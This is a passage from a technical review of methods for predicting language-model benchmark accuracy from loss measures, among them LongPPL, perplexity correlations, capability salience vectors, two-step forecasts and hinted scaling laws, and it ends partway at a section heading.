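In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the losses of 31 open models with their scores on 12 benchmarks. The title refers to data compression because a program can use a model's probabilities to compress a text to about as many bits as the model's total loss on it. The researchers paired web pages with tests of knowledge and common sense, GitHub code with programming tests, and mathematics papers with mathematics tests. They used the newest text available, which the models were unlikely to have trained on. To compare models with different tokenizers, they measured the loss in bits per character.

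In each of the three areas, the correlation between loss and average score was about −0.95. Across all three combined, a straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. The models came from many developers and differed in training data, tokenizer and sometimes architecture, so this is much stronger evidence than a curve within one model family.

How well loss predicted benchmark scores depended on the text used to measure it. Loss on web pages predicted mathematics scores much less well than loss on mathematics papers, and loss on code predicted knowledge poorly. For MMLU, the correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930 when Huang and colleagues replaced web pages with textbooks. When models solved mathematical word problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better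 than loss on either alone. These differences are close to the discriminant evidence that construct validity requires, although the researchers did not control for model size, which ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters.

Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than the line predicted from their losses, and the researchers left them out of the fit. They had separate evidence that these models had trained on benchmark problems, so the exclusion is defensible. But a model that had really learned to solve such problems by training on many similar exercises might also score above the line, because exercises do little to help a model predict research papers. Domain loss can therefore fail to reflect a capability that comes from training on the task itself.

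The relationship can't be a straight line everywhere, since accuracy can't rise above 100% and the loss can't fall below the entropy of the text. Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models and warn that their findings may not apply to models in which an ability has yet to appear. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) re-examines the relationship for programming, using a benchmark that covers several languages and kinds of task.

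### Late loss minus early loss

Tokens late in a text are usually easier to predict than early ones, because the model has more to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to measure how much a model learns from the text in front of it. Their in-context learning score is

score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

averaged over many texts. A score further below zero means that the model benefits more from the additional 450 tokens. The researchers chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but they report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

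In every model with more than one layer, the score improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that these heads could form earlier, the improvement also came earlier. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the benefit from context. These interventions connect the score to a known mechanism in small models, so its meaning there is unusually well supported. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

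Yet the score hardly depends on model size. The researchers describe all their models, including six with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, as having roughly the same score as one another before the transition, and again after it. They trained each model only once and compared the scores by looking at plots, so they could have missed small differences between sizes.

In an invented example, a small model has a loss of 4.0 nats on the 50th token and 3.5 on the 500th, and a large model has losses of 2.7 and 2.2. The score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so both models score −0.5. If the score stays constant as models grow, the larger model's whole advantage on the 500th token is already present at the 50th.

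The in-context learning score can show whether a model has learned this way of using context, but it gives almost no information about progress after that. A search for components that follow a power law would discard the score, even though its meaning is better established than that of error-entropy.

The constant score doesn't show that large and small models use context equally well, either. A large model may learn from 50 tokens what a small one learns from 500, which would lower its loss at both positions and leave the difference unchanged. The score also averages over all kinds of text. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

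### Tokens that depend on distant text

A token's position doesn't show whether the model needs distant text to predict it, since the 500th token could be the end of a common phrase. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that ordinary perplexity may reflect only how well a model uses nearby text.

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first studied LongEval, a task in which a model has to find a number in a long document. As they lengthened the prompt from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of one model, Yi-6B, fell from 100% to 48%. Its perplexity on the digits of the answer rose from 1.49 to 2.08. On the rest of the reply, which only repeats the wording of the question, perplexity rose only from 2.15 to 2.24.

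Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a strong model, the evaluator, to find the tokens that matter. The evaluator predicts each token once from all the earlier text and once from only about the last 4,000 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

- ln p(token, given all earlier text) − ln p(token, given nearby text only) > 2
- ln p(token, given all earlier text) > −2

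The first condition requires the distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times as likely. The second requires a probability of at least 13.5% with the full text, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. If the full text raises the probability of a surname from 3% to 60%, the surname is a key token. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is just as large in proportion but fails the second condition. On LongEval, the first condition alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and the two together reached 98.2%.

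LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens only. The researchers computed it for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. The table shows the correlations, which should be negative because lower perplexity is better.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
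| Perplexity on repeated phrases only | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| All tokens, weighted by benefit from distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The comparison included only nine models, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.84 is wide, from about −0.40 to −0.97. Ordinary perplexity was also at a disadvantage because the models had different tokenizers. The two Qwen models, which have a large vocabulary, had perplexities of about 5, while the Mistral model had 4.25. Bits per byte would have been a fairer baseline.

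The measure stops working if each model selects its own key tokens. Seven of the nine models then scored between 1.64 and 1.68. This happens because of the second condition, as a model gives a low probability to a token it fails to predict, which removes that failure from its average. An outside evaluator selects the same tokens for every model, and even one with 8 billion parameters gave correlations of −0.89 or stronger.

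Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the tokens in the government reports depended strongly on distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that in almost all of its settings, over 40% of tokens became more predictable when the context doubled in length. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the 40% figure includes any improvement, however small. Many other tokens became less predictable, so most of these changes may be minor fluctuations.

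Later work has found limits to LongPPL. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) used it to compare model designs and had to skip texts with fewer than ten key tokens, because the results sometimes became extremely large. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied it to short texts of step-by-step reasoning. Two versions of LongPPL reached rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. This shows that LongPPL has a narrow use, but it doesn't count against LongPPL in that use, because distant text hardly matters in such short texts.

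The best evidence that these tokens matter comes from a training experiment. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books and gave more weight to tokens that benefited from distant text. After 200 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the training text was scientific papers, the scores were closer, at 16% and 14%. Both methods gave the same average performance on six ordinary benchmarks.

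### Weighting websites by benchmark scores

Unlike the researchers discussed so far, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, used models' benchmark scores to choose the text. They measured the losses of 90 open models on pages from 9,841 websites, then compared the models in pairs. A website gets a high coefficient for a benchmark if the model with the better benchmark score usually also has the lower loss on that site. The coefficients can serve as weights in an average of the site losses, which should track the benchmark.

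With 9,841 free weights and only 90 models, an ordinary regression could reproduce almost any set of scores. Thrush and colleagues reduce this risk by calculating each site's coefficient separately and using only the rank order of the losses. To test the result, they estimated the coefficients from four fifths of the models and predicted the ranking of the rest, repeating this five times. The predictions were generally accurate, even for models with unusual architectures such as Mamba, but worse for models trained on unusual data, such as the Phi family. Changing the training data also shifts the curve relating total loss to capability, so weighting the websites doesn't fully solve that problem.

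The method is meant to select training data. If a lower loss on certain websites goes with a better benchmark score, training on those sites might improve the score. The researchers tested this by training 160-million-parameter models on text selected for eight benchmarks. Their method had an average rank of 1.75 among seven ways of choosing the data. Only a hand-built filter did better, with an average rank of 1.375, and its language was chosen by hand for each benchmark.

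They then announced further experiments before running them, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a combined score over 22 benchmarks. The method gave consistent gains on raw web text, which grew with model size, but no benefit on text that others had already filtered heavily. The coefficients for the filtered text all lay between 0.23 and 0.33, which gave little basis for choosing one site over another.

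These experiments support the weighted loss in a way that correlations cannot, because the researchers changed what the models learned and the benchmark scores changed as predicted.

### The Capability Salience Vector

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) learn a weight for every token because they found that open models with the same average loss can score very differently on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

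Their text consists of 550 examples taken from the benchmarks themselves, including 50 with worked reasoning. They convert each model's losses to a common tokenizer by spreading the loss on every token evenly over its characters and adding it up again. A small language model, InternLM2.5 with 1.8 billion parameters, then reads the text. Instead of predicting the next token, it outputs a weight w for each token through a single trainable layer, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The capability score of the model under test is

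C = (1/number of characters) · Σ w · loss

An S-shaped curve turns this into a predicted benchmark score:

predicted score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−a·(C − b)))

Here g is the score expected from guessing, and a and b determine how steep the curve is and where it rises. The method alternates between two steps. It first keeps the weights fixed and finds the a and b that best predict the known models' benchmark scores. It then keeps a and b fixed and adjusts the layer that produces the weights to predict the same scores. Most tasks reached their best result within 300 rounds, which took one to three hours on a single processor.

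Ge and colleagues learned the weights from 38 smaller models in nine families, used 11 others to select the best version, and tested that version on 10 more with 20 to 72 billion parameters. Each group included both base and chat models. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Learned weights | Plain average of all tokens |
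|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4.8 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 |

The learned weights did much better on five benchmarks and slightly worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. (The loss on the correct answers alone did worse than both on all six.)

The plain average is a weak baseline here, though. Four of the test models scored 76.0, 77.7, 82.7 and 83.7% on MMLU. Ignoring the losses and predicting 77.0% for all four, the score of Qwen1.5-72B, one of the models used for selection, would have missed by about 4.5 points. An error of 3.8 points over all ten models therefore means that the predictions are in roughly the right range, but they give little information about which of two strong models is better.

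The researchers also trained two series of their own models on different mixtures of the same data sources. They report a mean squared error of about 0.0001 for predictions during training, which is a typical error of about one percentage point. But they learned the weights partly from early checkpoints of both series, so the method had already been fitted to models trained on the test mixture.

The learned weights look sensible in one example, a text in which several people repeatedly swap coloured balls. The highest weights fall on tokens that require keeping track of who has which ball.

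The tests compute each model's capability score from that model's own losses, so they don't show that the method can forecast the performance of a model that hasn't been trained yet. To make a forecast, a developer would first have to extrapolate the weighted loss from smaller models. But a weighted loss that depends heavily on a few tokens may change abruptly, since the loss on a single token often does.

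### What fitted weights measure

Weights fitted to benchmark scores turn a measure into a regression on those benchmarks. Suppose three models have the following losses on three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three models have the same average loss. With weights of 0.25, 1.25 and 2.25, the weighted sums are 4, 5 and 6, and model A looks best. Reversing the order of the weights gives 6, 5 and 4, and model C looks best. Whatever the benchmark scores are, some set of weights reproduces them, so a perfect fit to these three models would not be evidence that the weighted loss measures the capability.

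The Capability Salience Vector is less flexible than this, because a single layer produces all the weights and gives similar weights to tokens that the network represents similarly. But such a layer usually has over a thousand adjustable numbers, far more than the 38 models used to fit it, so only tests on new cases can show whether the weights have captured a capability. The studies differ greatly in how new their test cases were.

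| Measure | What researchers fitted or tuned | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain loss (Huang and colleagues) | A straight line | Nothing held out | Correlation of about −0.95 in each area |
| LongPPL (Fang and colleagues) | Two thresholds, set on LongEval | Two other benchmarks | Correlations of −0.96 and −0.84 |
| Website weights (Thrush and colleagues) | One coefficient per website | A random fifth of the models; new training runs | Generally accurate, but worse for unusual data; gains on raw web text |
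| Capability Salience Vector (Ge and colleagues) | Token weights and a curve | Larger models from the same families | Errors of 4 to 8 points |
| Combined token measures (Patel and colleagues) | A mixture of 80 measures | Other tasks | Mean rank correlation of 0.81 |

All ten test models for the Capability Salience Vector have smaller relatives among the models used to determine the weights, which makes the test much easier. If Qwen models do unusually well on certain tokens because of their training data, and also have high benchmark scores, the method can learn to give those tokens more weight. It would then predict the larger Qwen models' scores well even if the tokens had nothing to do with the tested ability. Testing on model families that were not used to determine the weights would reveal this. The random split by Thrush and colleagues can also put close relatives on both sides, but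 their training experiments don't depend on that split.

Ge and colleagues tested each set of weights only on the benchmark it was fitted to. If weights fitted to GSM8K captured mathematical ability, they should also predict scores on a different mathematics test, and predict them better than weights fitted to MMLU do. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the weights reflect the style of GSM8K's questions instead, especially since the validation text comes from the same benchmarks.

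A regression on benchmark scores can still help a developer predict how a half-trained model will score on MMLU, even if the token weights mean nothing else. But the method needs models whose scores already differ, so it can't find the tokens that matter for a capability no model has yet. Domain loss and LongPPL don't have this limitation, because researchers can choose the text, or the rule for selecting tokens, before any model succeeds at the task.

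## Loss on correct answers and the steps from there to accuracy

Researchers can measure the loss on a task's correct answers instead of searching ordinary text for the tokens that matter to the task. This answer loss is the usual per-token loss, averaged over only the tokens of a correct answer, given the question. For example, if "Canberra" takes two tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 after "The capital of Australia is", the answer loss is 0.458 nats per token.

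Answer loss applies the training objective to text that researchers chose, so it is not a term of the training loss. The test questions should not appear in the training text, and answer loss may not fall smoothly even when training loss does. Its advantage over accuracy is that it can improve while a model still gets every answer wrong. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* used it on GSM8K and HumanEval for this reason. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) also found loss more stable than accuracy on single tasks.

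### Forecasting in two steps

To forecast accuracy, developers fit one curve from compute to answer loss and another from answer loss to accuracy. A common choice is a power law with an offset, followed by an S-shaped curve:

answer loss = E + A · C^(−α)

accuracy = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(k · (answer loss − m)))

Here C is compute, and the S-shaped curve has guessing accuracy g, midpoint m and steepness k. Ge and colleagues used the same kind of curve for weighted losses. The developer puts the planned compute into the upper formula and the resulting answer loss into the lower one.

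The table shows an invented four-option test with E = 0.4, k = 10 and m = 0.8. The part of the answer loss above E halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | Answer loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.0 | 25.0% |
| 10^21 | 1.2 | 26.3% |
| 10^22 | 0.8 | 62.5% |
| 10^23 | 0.6 | 91.1% |

A developer who has trained only the two smallest models can see clear progress in answer loss but almost none in accuracy. Two accuracies close to 25% are of very little use for predicting where accuracy will begin to rise, as with the flat MMLU scores discussed earlier.

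Small errors in the forecast loss also matter most where accuracy rises fastest. If the developer predicts an answer loss of 0.85 instead of 0.80 for the model at 10^22 FLOP, the predicted accuracy drops from 62.5% to 53.3%. For the model at 10^21 FLOP, an error of the same size changes the predicted accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### Llama 3 and the model ladders

Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models in 2024, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The company's developers related compute to a normalized loss on the correct options of multiple-choice questions, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

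*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on eight tasks. A ladder is a series of small models trained to make forecasts about a large one. The researchers predicted each task's answer loss from model size and amount of data, then predicted accuracy from the answer loss. They made these forecasts for two large models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took 1% of the compute used to train the two large models.

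On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within two percentage points of the true accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Bhagia and colleagues found that scores on these four tended to vary more, and that using fewer ladder models and less compute often made the forecasts worse. An error of two points is small enough for planning, but a developer needs to know beforehand whether the forecast for a given task is likely to be that close.

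The ladder method also depends on the multiple-choice format. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which loss to use when a model has to write a program or a free-form answer.

Researchers have since used two-step forecasts to choose training data. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) fits both curves to models with up to about a billion parameters, to avoid training a large model on every candidate dataset. Its forecasts start from the loss on validation text instead of answer loss. Choosing a dataset is easier than forecasting an exact score, because an error that affects all the datasets equally doesn't change which one looks best.

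*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts benchmark accuracy from losses on many validation sets and reports that an accurate fit needs more than 200 of them. It gets enough data points with little extra compute by testing many checkpoints from each training run. But checkpoints from the same run are very similar, so they do little to prevent a fit with 200 losses from overfitting to a few runs.

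### From the answer's probability to the model's choice

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where predictability is lost between answer loss and accuracy. They tested models and checkpoints from five families, including Pythia and OLMo, on widely used multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly models' scores correlated with training compute.

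They repeated this for every quantity that a program computes when calculating accuracy. The table gives their rank correlations on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

| Quantity | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Correct answer's share of the probability given to the options | About 40% |
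| Accuracy | Lower still |

Converting the log-probability to a probability can't affect a rank correlation, because it doesn't change the order of the models. The large drop comes from dividing by the total probability of the listed options, which makes the score also depend on the wrong answers. Accuracy depends only on which option scores highest, and this weakens the correlation further. Ranking the quantities by correlation gave much the same order on other benchmarks.

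A question with two options shows how the wrong answer can spoil a forecast.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Answer loss | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Right answer's share of the two | 67% | 44% |
| Model's choice | Right | Wrong |

The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 nats, yet the larger model gets the question wrong. This could happen if the larger model has learned that a city name comes next and gives more probability to every plausible city. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute increases. But across cases where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude.

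A smoother score doesn't solve the problem, since the Brier score was about as weakly correlated with compute as the correct answer's share was. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they don't know whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

The study also argues that shifts among wrong answers don't average out over a benchmark. This is true in that average answer loss does not determine average accuracy. But accuracy over a benchmark can rise smoothly with compute, just as total loss falls smoothly while the loss on single tokens changes abruptly. The correlation for a single question can also understate predictability, because a question that every model answers correctly shows no correlation with compute. The study explains why answer loss is a poor substitute for accuracy on a given question, but leaves open how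 predictable a benchmark's average score is.

### Many correct tokens in a row

When a model has to write its answer, there are no listed options, but there is a different reason for accuracy to rise suddenly. Suppose only one answer counts as correct, it is N tokens long, and the model has a probability p of writing each token correctly if the previous ones were correct. The probability of writing the whole answer correctly is

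success = p × p × … × p = p^N

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Success with N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 95% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 99% | 90% | 61% |

The probability per token rises by only nine percentage points, but the model goes from almost never getting all 50 tokens right to doing so more than half the time. On a test with 200 questions, a model with a success rate of 0.5% has a 36% chance of solving none. A graph of the scores would probably show a flat line followed by a jump.

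The jump disappears if one plots a different quantity. The loss per token is −ln p, so

−ln(success) = N · (loss per token)

If the loss per token follows a power law in compute, then −ln(success) does too.

The calculation assumes that every token is equally hard and that errors are independent. Neither assumption is necessary for a single question, because at temperature 1 the probability of sampling a particular answer is exactly the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The assumptions matter when someone calculates a benchmark score from an average loss.

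For example, suppose a model has an average loss of 0.051 nats per token on 50-token answers. If all the questions are equally hard, its success rate is 7.7%. If it has zero loss on half the questions and twice the average loss on the other half, its average loss is the same, but its success rate is about 50%. When errors cluster in the hardest questions, accuracy is higher than the simple formula predicts and usually rises more gradually.

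This calculation helps explain the debate over emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues summarize earlier work, some of it their own, which found that apparently unpredictable jumps can result from the choice of metric or from too few test samples. A jump in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that anything changed suddenly inside the model.

Not every jump is an artifact of scoring. Du and colleagues found that the probability of the correct option on MMLU stayed at chance until the training loss fell to a threshold. Lourie and colleagues conclude in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a well-chosen metric can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it. A jump that does come from scoring can still matter in practice, because a 50-token program that fails on one wrong token is of little use to its user even if the other 49 are correct.

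### How often accuracy scales irregularly

The estimate that only 39% of tasks scale reliably comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study, in which researchers had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed

performance = a · e^(c · loss) + b

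where the loss is the total loss on a validation text. Plotted against e^(c · loss), such scores form a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks met this condition. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve with a sudden rise.

The result depends partly on this definition. Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped curves as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, even if all the points lie close to the curve. They also examine one task at a time, whereas the original researchers claimed clearer trends for averages over dozens of benchmarks.

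They found that the choice of validation text can change which training data looks better. When they measured loss on the web text of C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama (a different collection) followed the same curve relating loss to performance on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, switching the validation text reversed which training collection looked better.

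Answer loss avoids this particular problem because the task supplies the text. The 39% figure is for forecasts from total loss, so it does not show how often forecasts from answer loss would fail.

Lourie and colleagues also compared the earlier results with those of another group that had used ten of the same tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Some irregular scaling therefore comes from how researchers set up a test, and a better setup might remove it. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

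### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues leave out the loss altogether. For models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they use the formula

−ln(accuracy) = A · C^(−α)

where C is compute and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

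Suppose a model has an accuracy of 40% and α is 0.2. Its −ln(accuracy) is 0.916. With 6.7 times as much compute, this falls to 0.626, an accuracy of 53.5%. The formula has the same form as the scaling law for top-k accuracy. It would also follow from the calculation for N tokens if all the questions were equally hard and the loss per token followed a power law without an offset.

Krajewski and colleagues, who presented the work at ICLR 2026, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks, extrapolating to training budgets up to 6.7 times larger.

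The mean error was 2.0 percentage points. It was smallest on SciQ, a test of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. On LBPP, a programming benchmark, the error was 1.5 points, but the actual score was so low that this was 13% of it.

The formula assumes that a model with unlimited compute would score 100%, which isn't true if a benchmark contains mistakes. If 5% of the official answers are wrong and a model never reproduces those mistakes, its measured accuracy can't exceed 95%, so −ln(accuracy) can't fall below 0.051. At a measured accuracy of 90%, −ln(accuracy) is 0.105, and almost half of that would remain even with unlimited compute. Krajewski and colleagues also give a version of the formula with a maximum accuracy below 100%.

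OpenAI had already made a direct forecast for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it used models trained with 1,000 times less compute to predict the average log of GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval. OpenAI also noted that success on a single problem can fall with scale even when the average improves smoothly.

### Why the two studies disagree

Lourie and colleagues warn that predictable scaling is the exception. Krajewski and colleagues forecast all 12 of their benchmarks fairly well, but they were testing something different.

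| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Several collections, from earlier studies | Mainly one mixture, with code and mathematics |
| Tasks | 46, including unusual ones from BIG-Bench | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Accuracy predicted from | Total loss on validation text | Compute |
| Test | Do the scores follow a straight line after a transformation? | How large is the error on models with more compute? |
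| Scores near chance | Kept | Left out of the fit if under 5 points above chance |
| Result | 18 of 46 tasks are predictable | Mean error of 2.0 points |

A task with an S-shaped curve could fail the test on the left but pass the one on the right, because Krajewski and colleagues' formula is itself S-shaped. Leaving out scores near chance also removes the flat part of the curve, where many irregular tasks cause problems.

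The choice of training data also matters. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. Eight of the 12 benchmarks rose more than ten points above chance, and the formula fitted those eight well. They acknowledge that their forecasts hold only for a given data mixture and are reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task. Given these limits, their results are compatible with the warning that developers should not assume scaling is predictable without checking.

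### Is the intermediate loss necessary?

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their formula with two-step forecasts on the same training runs. The mean error was 1.5 points for the direct formula, 4.4 points for a two-step forecast with a straight line from answer loss to accuracy, and 4.7 points with an S-shaped curve. (Their separate results for each benchmark average 2.0 points for the direct formula, so these numbers are only approximate.)

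They attribute the difference to compounding errors, since a small error in the predicted loss can become a large one in accuracy. The number of fitted constants may also matter. The direct formula has two, while their two-step method has four in the S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy and more in the curve from compute to loss. A simpler two-step method might have done better. Bhagia and colleagues also had to extrapolate much further, since their entire ladder used only 1% as much compute as the target models. The comparison supports direct forecasting when the extrapolation is short and the smaller models already score well above chance on the task.

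Neither method works well if all the small models score close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP solved only 0.5 to 2% of GSM8K problems, while the largest solved 25.9%. The rule of leaving out scores less than 5 points above chance would exclude all of these smaller models.

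The two-step forecast used answer loss on the worked solutions, with both curves fitted to the smaller models. It predicted accuracy near zero and missed the largest model's accuracy by 16 to 24 points. Answer loss changed steadily, but the smaller models' scores were near zero and contained too little information to fit the curve from loss to accuracy.

An earlier forecast for Delphi avoided this problem by fitting that curve to other developers' models, some of which already did better than the target. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried the same approach, the curve fitted well, but forecasts from much smaller models were poor because the predicted answer loss was slightly off and the largest model was close to the steepest part of the curve. A developer training the world's most capable model would also have no better models to fit the curve to.

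Van Adrichem and colleagues keep accuracy as the measure, rather than replacing it with a loss, and make the test easier. They give each model a hint, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some of the words hidden. In another version, they multiply a stronger model's raw token scores by a number H and add them to those of the model being tested. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger, even for models that solve almost nothing without help. They fit one formula that predicts accuracy from compute and hint strength, then set the hint strength to zero to forecast accuracy on the original test.

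Using only Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP and hints from a stronger model, the method predicted the largest model's GSM8K accuracy to within three points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' accuracy without hints gave a prediction that was 13 points too low. But predicting this well required repeated training runs. With only one run at each of the original compute budgets, the average error over all forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs verified solutions, which may not exist for the hardest problems.

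A hint that makes a test easier is useful only if it helps a model more when the model is already closer to solving the problem alone. If a program instead replaced some of each model's answers with the correct ones, all models with zero accuracy would improve by the same amount, and the new scores wouldn't show which was closer to succeeding.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that answer loss, which is meant to reveal the same kind of hidden progress, did so poorly across model families. They used it to rank seven models that solved less than 1% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compared the result with a ranking based on thousands of attempts per problem. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Answer loss scored 0.33 on the AIME, about as good as a ranking based on two attempts per problem.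 On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, it scored −0.05 for seven models with accuracies between 1.7 and 3.0%. These models differ so little that they would be hard to rank by any method, but a ranking based on a single attempt per problem, with part of the solution as a hint, was clearly better on both tests.

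## What next-token loss misses about long answers and later training

Researchers usually quote the loss per token, which can make a long answer look better predicted than it is. Suppose a model's reducible loss is only 0.01 nats per token. This adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, so the probability the model gives a human answer is, by geometric mean, about 22,000 times smaller than the true one. That does not by itself show that the model will rarely write a good long answer.

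*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can be wrong. A total of 10 nats can come from a moderate shortfall on every answer or a complete failure on a few, and only the first would make good answers rare everywhere.

### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which a model gives good complete answers enough probability for someone to find them in a limited number of samples. To measure it, take answers y to prompts x from a reference distribution π, such as the answers that competent people write. If the model's distribution is π̂, then

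Cov_N = the share of reference answers for which π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

This is a failure rate, so lower is better. An answer counts as a failure if the model gives it at most 1/N of the probability that the reference does. The table compares two hypothetical models with the same divergence.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss on each answer | 10 nats on all answers | About 0 on 95% of answers, 200 nats on 5% |
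| Average excess loss (KL divergence) | 10 nats | About 10 nats |
| Cov_100 | 100% | 5% |

The logarithm of the ratio is the model's excess loss on a whole answer. KL divergence is the average of these excess losses, and coverage, Cov_N, is the share of answers whose excess loss is at least ln N. Because coverage only counts the answers that reach this threshold, it is not a component of the loss.

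Cov_M matters for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward, such as code that passes its tests. If the reward is either right or wrong, the success rate is pass@N, the share of problems that at least one of N attempts solves. Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M · ln(1/ε), the success rate of best-of-N is at most Cov_M + ε below the reference's. For example, if Cov_100 is 5% and ε is 1%, 922 samples are enough to come within six percentage points of the reference.

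They also prove that good coverage is necessary, but in a weaker sense. For any model and any N, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. They construct this task by rewarding only the answers the model misses. On a real task, such as proving a theorem, a model might miss every proof a human would write and still succeed with a different one.

The reference also has to contain good answers. If 10% of human answers to a class of questions are correct and the model's Cov_10 on human answers is 0.5%, its Cov_100 on correct answers is at most 5%. If only one human answer in 1,000 is correct, the same kind of calculation allows a failure rate up to 1,000 times higher on correct answers, so the guarantee is usually worthless. The theory is therefore most informative about abilities that people already show in the training text.

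### Why long answers need not be a problem

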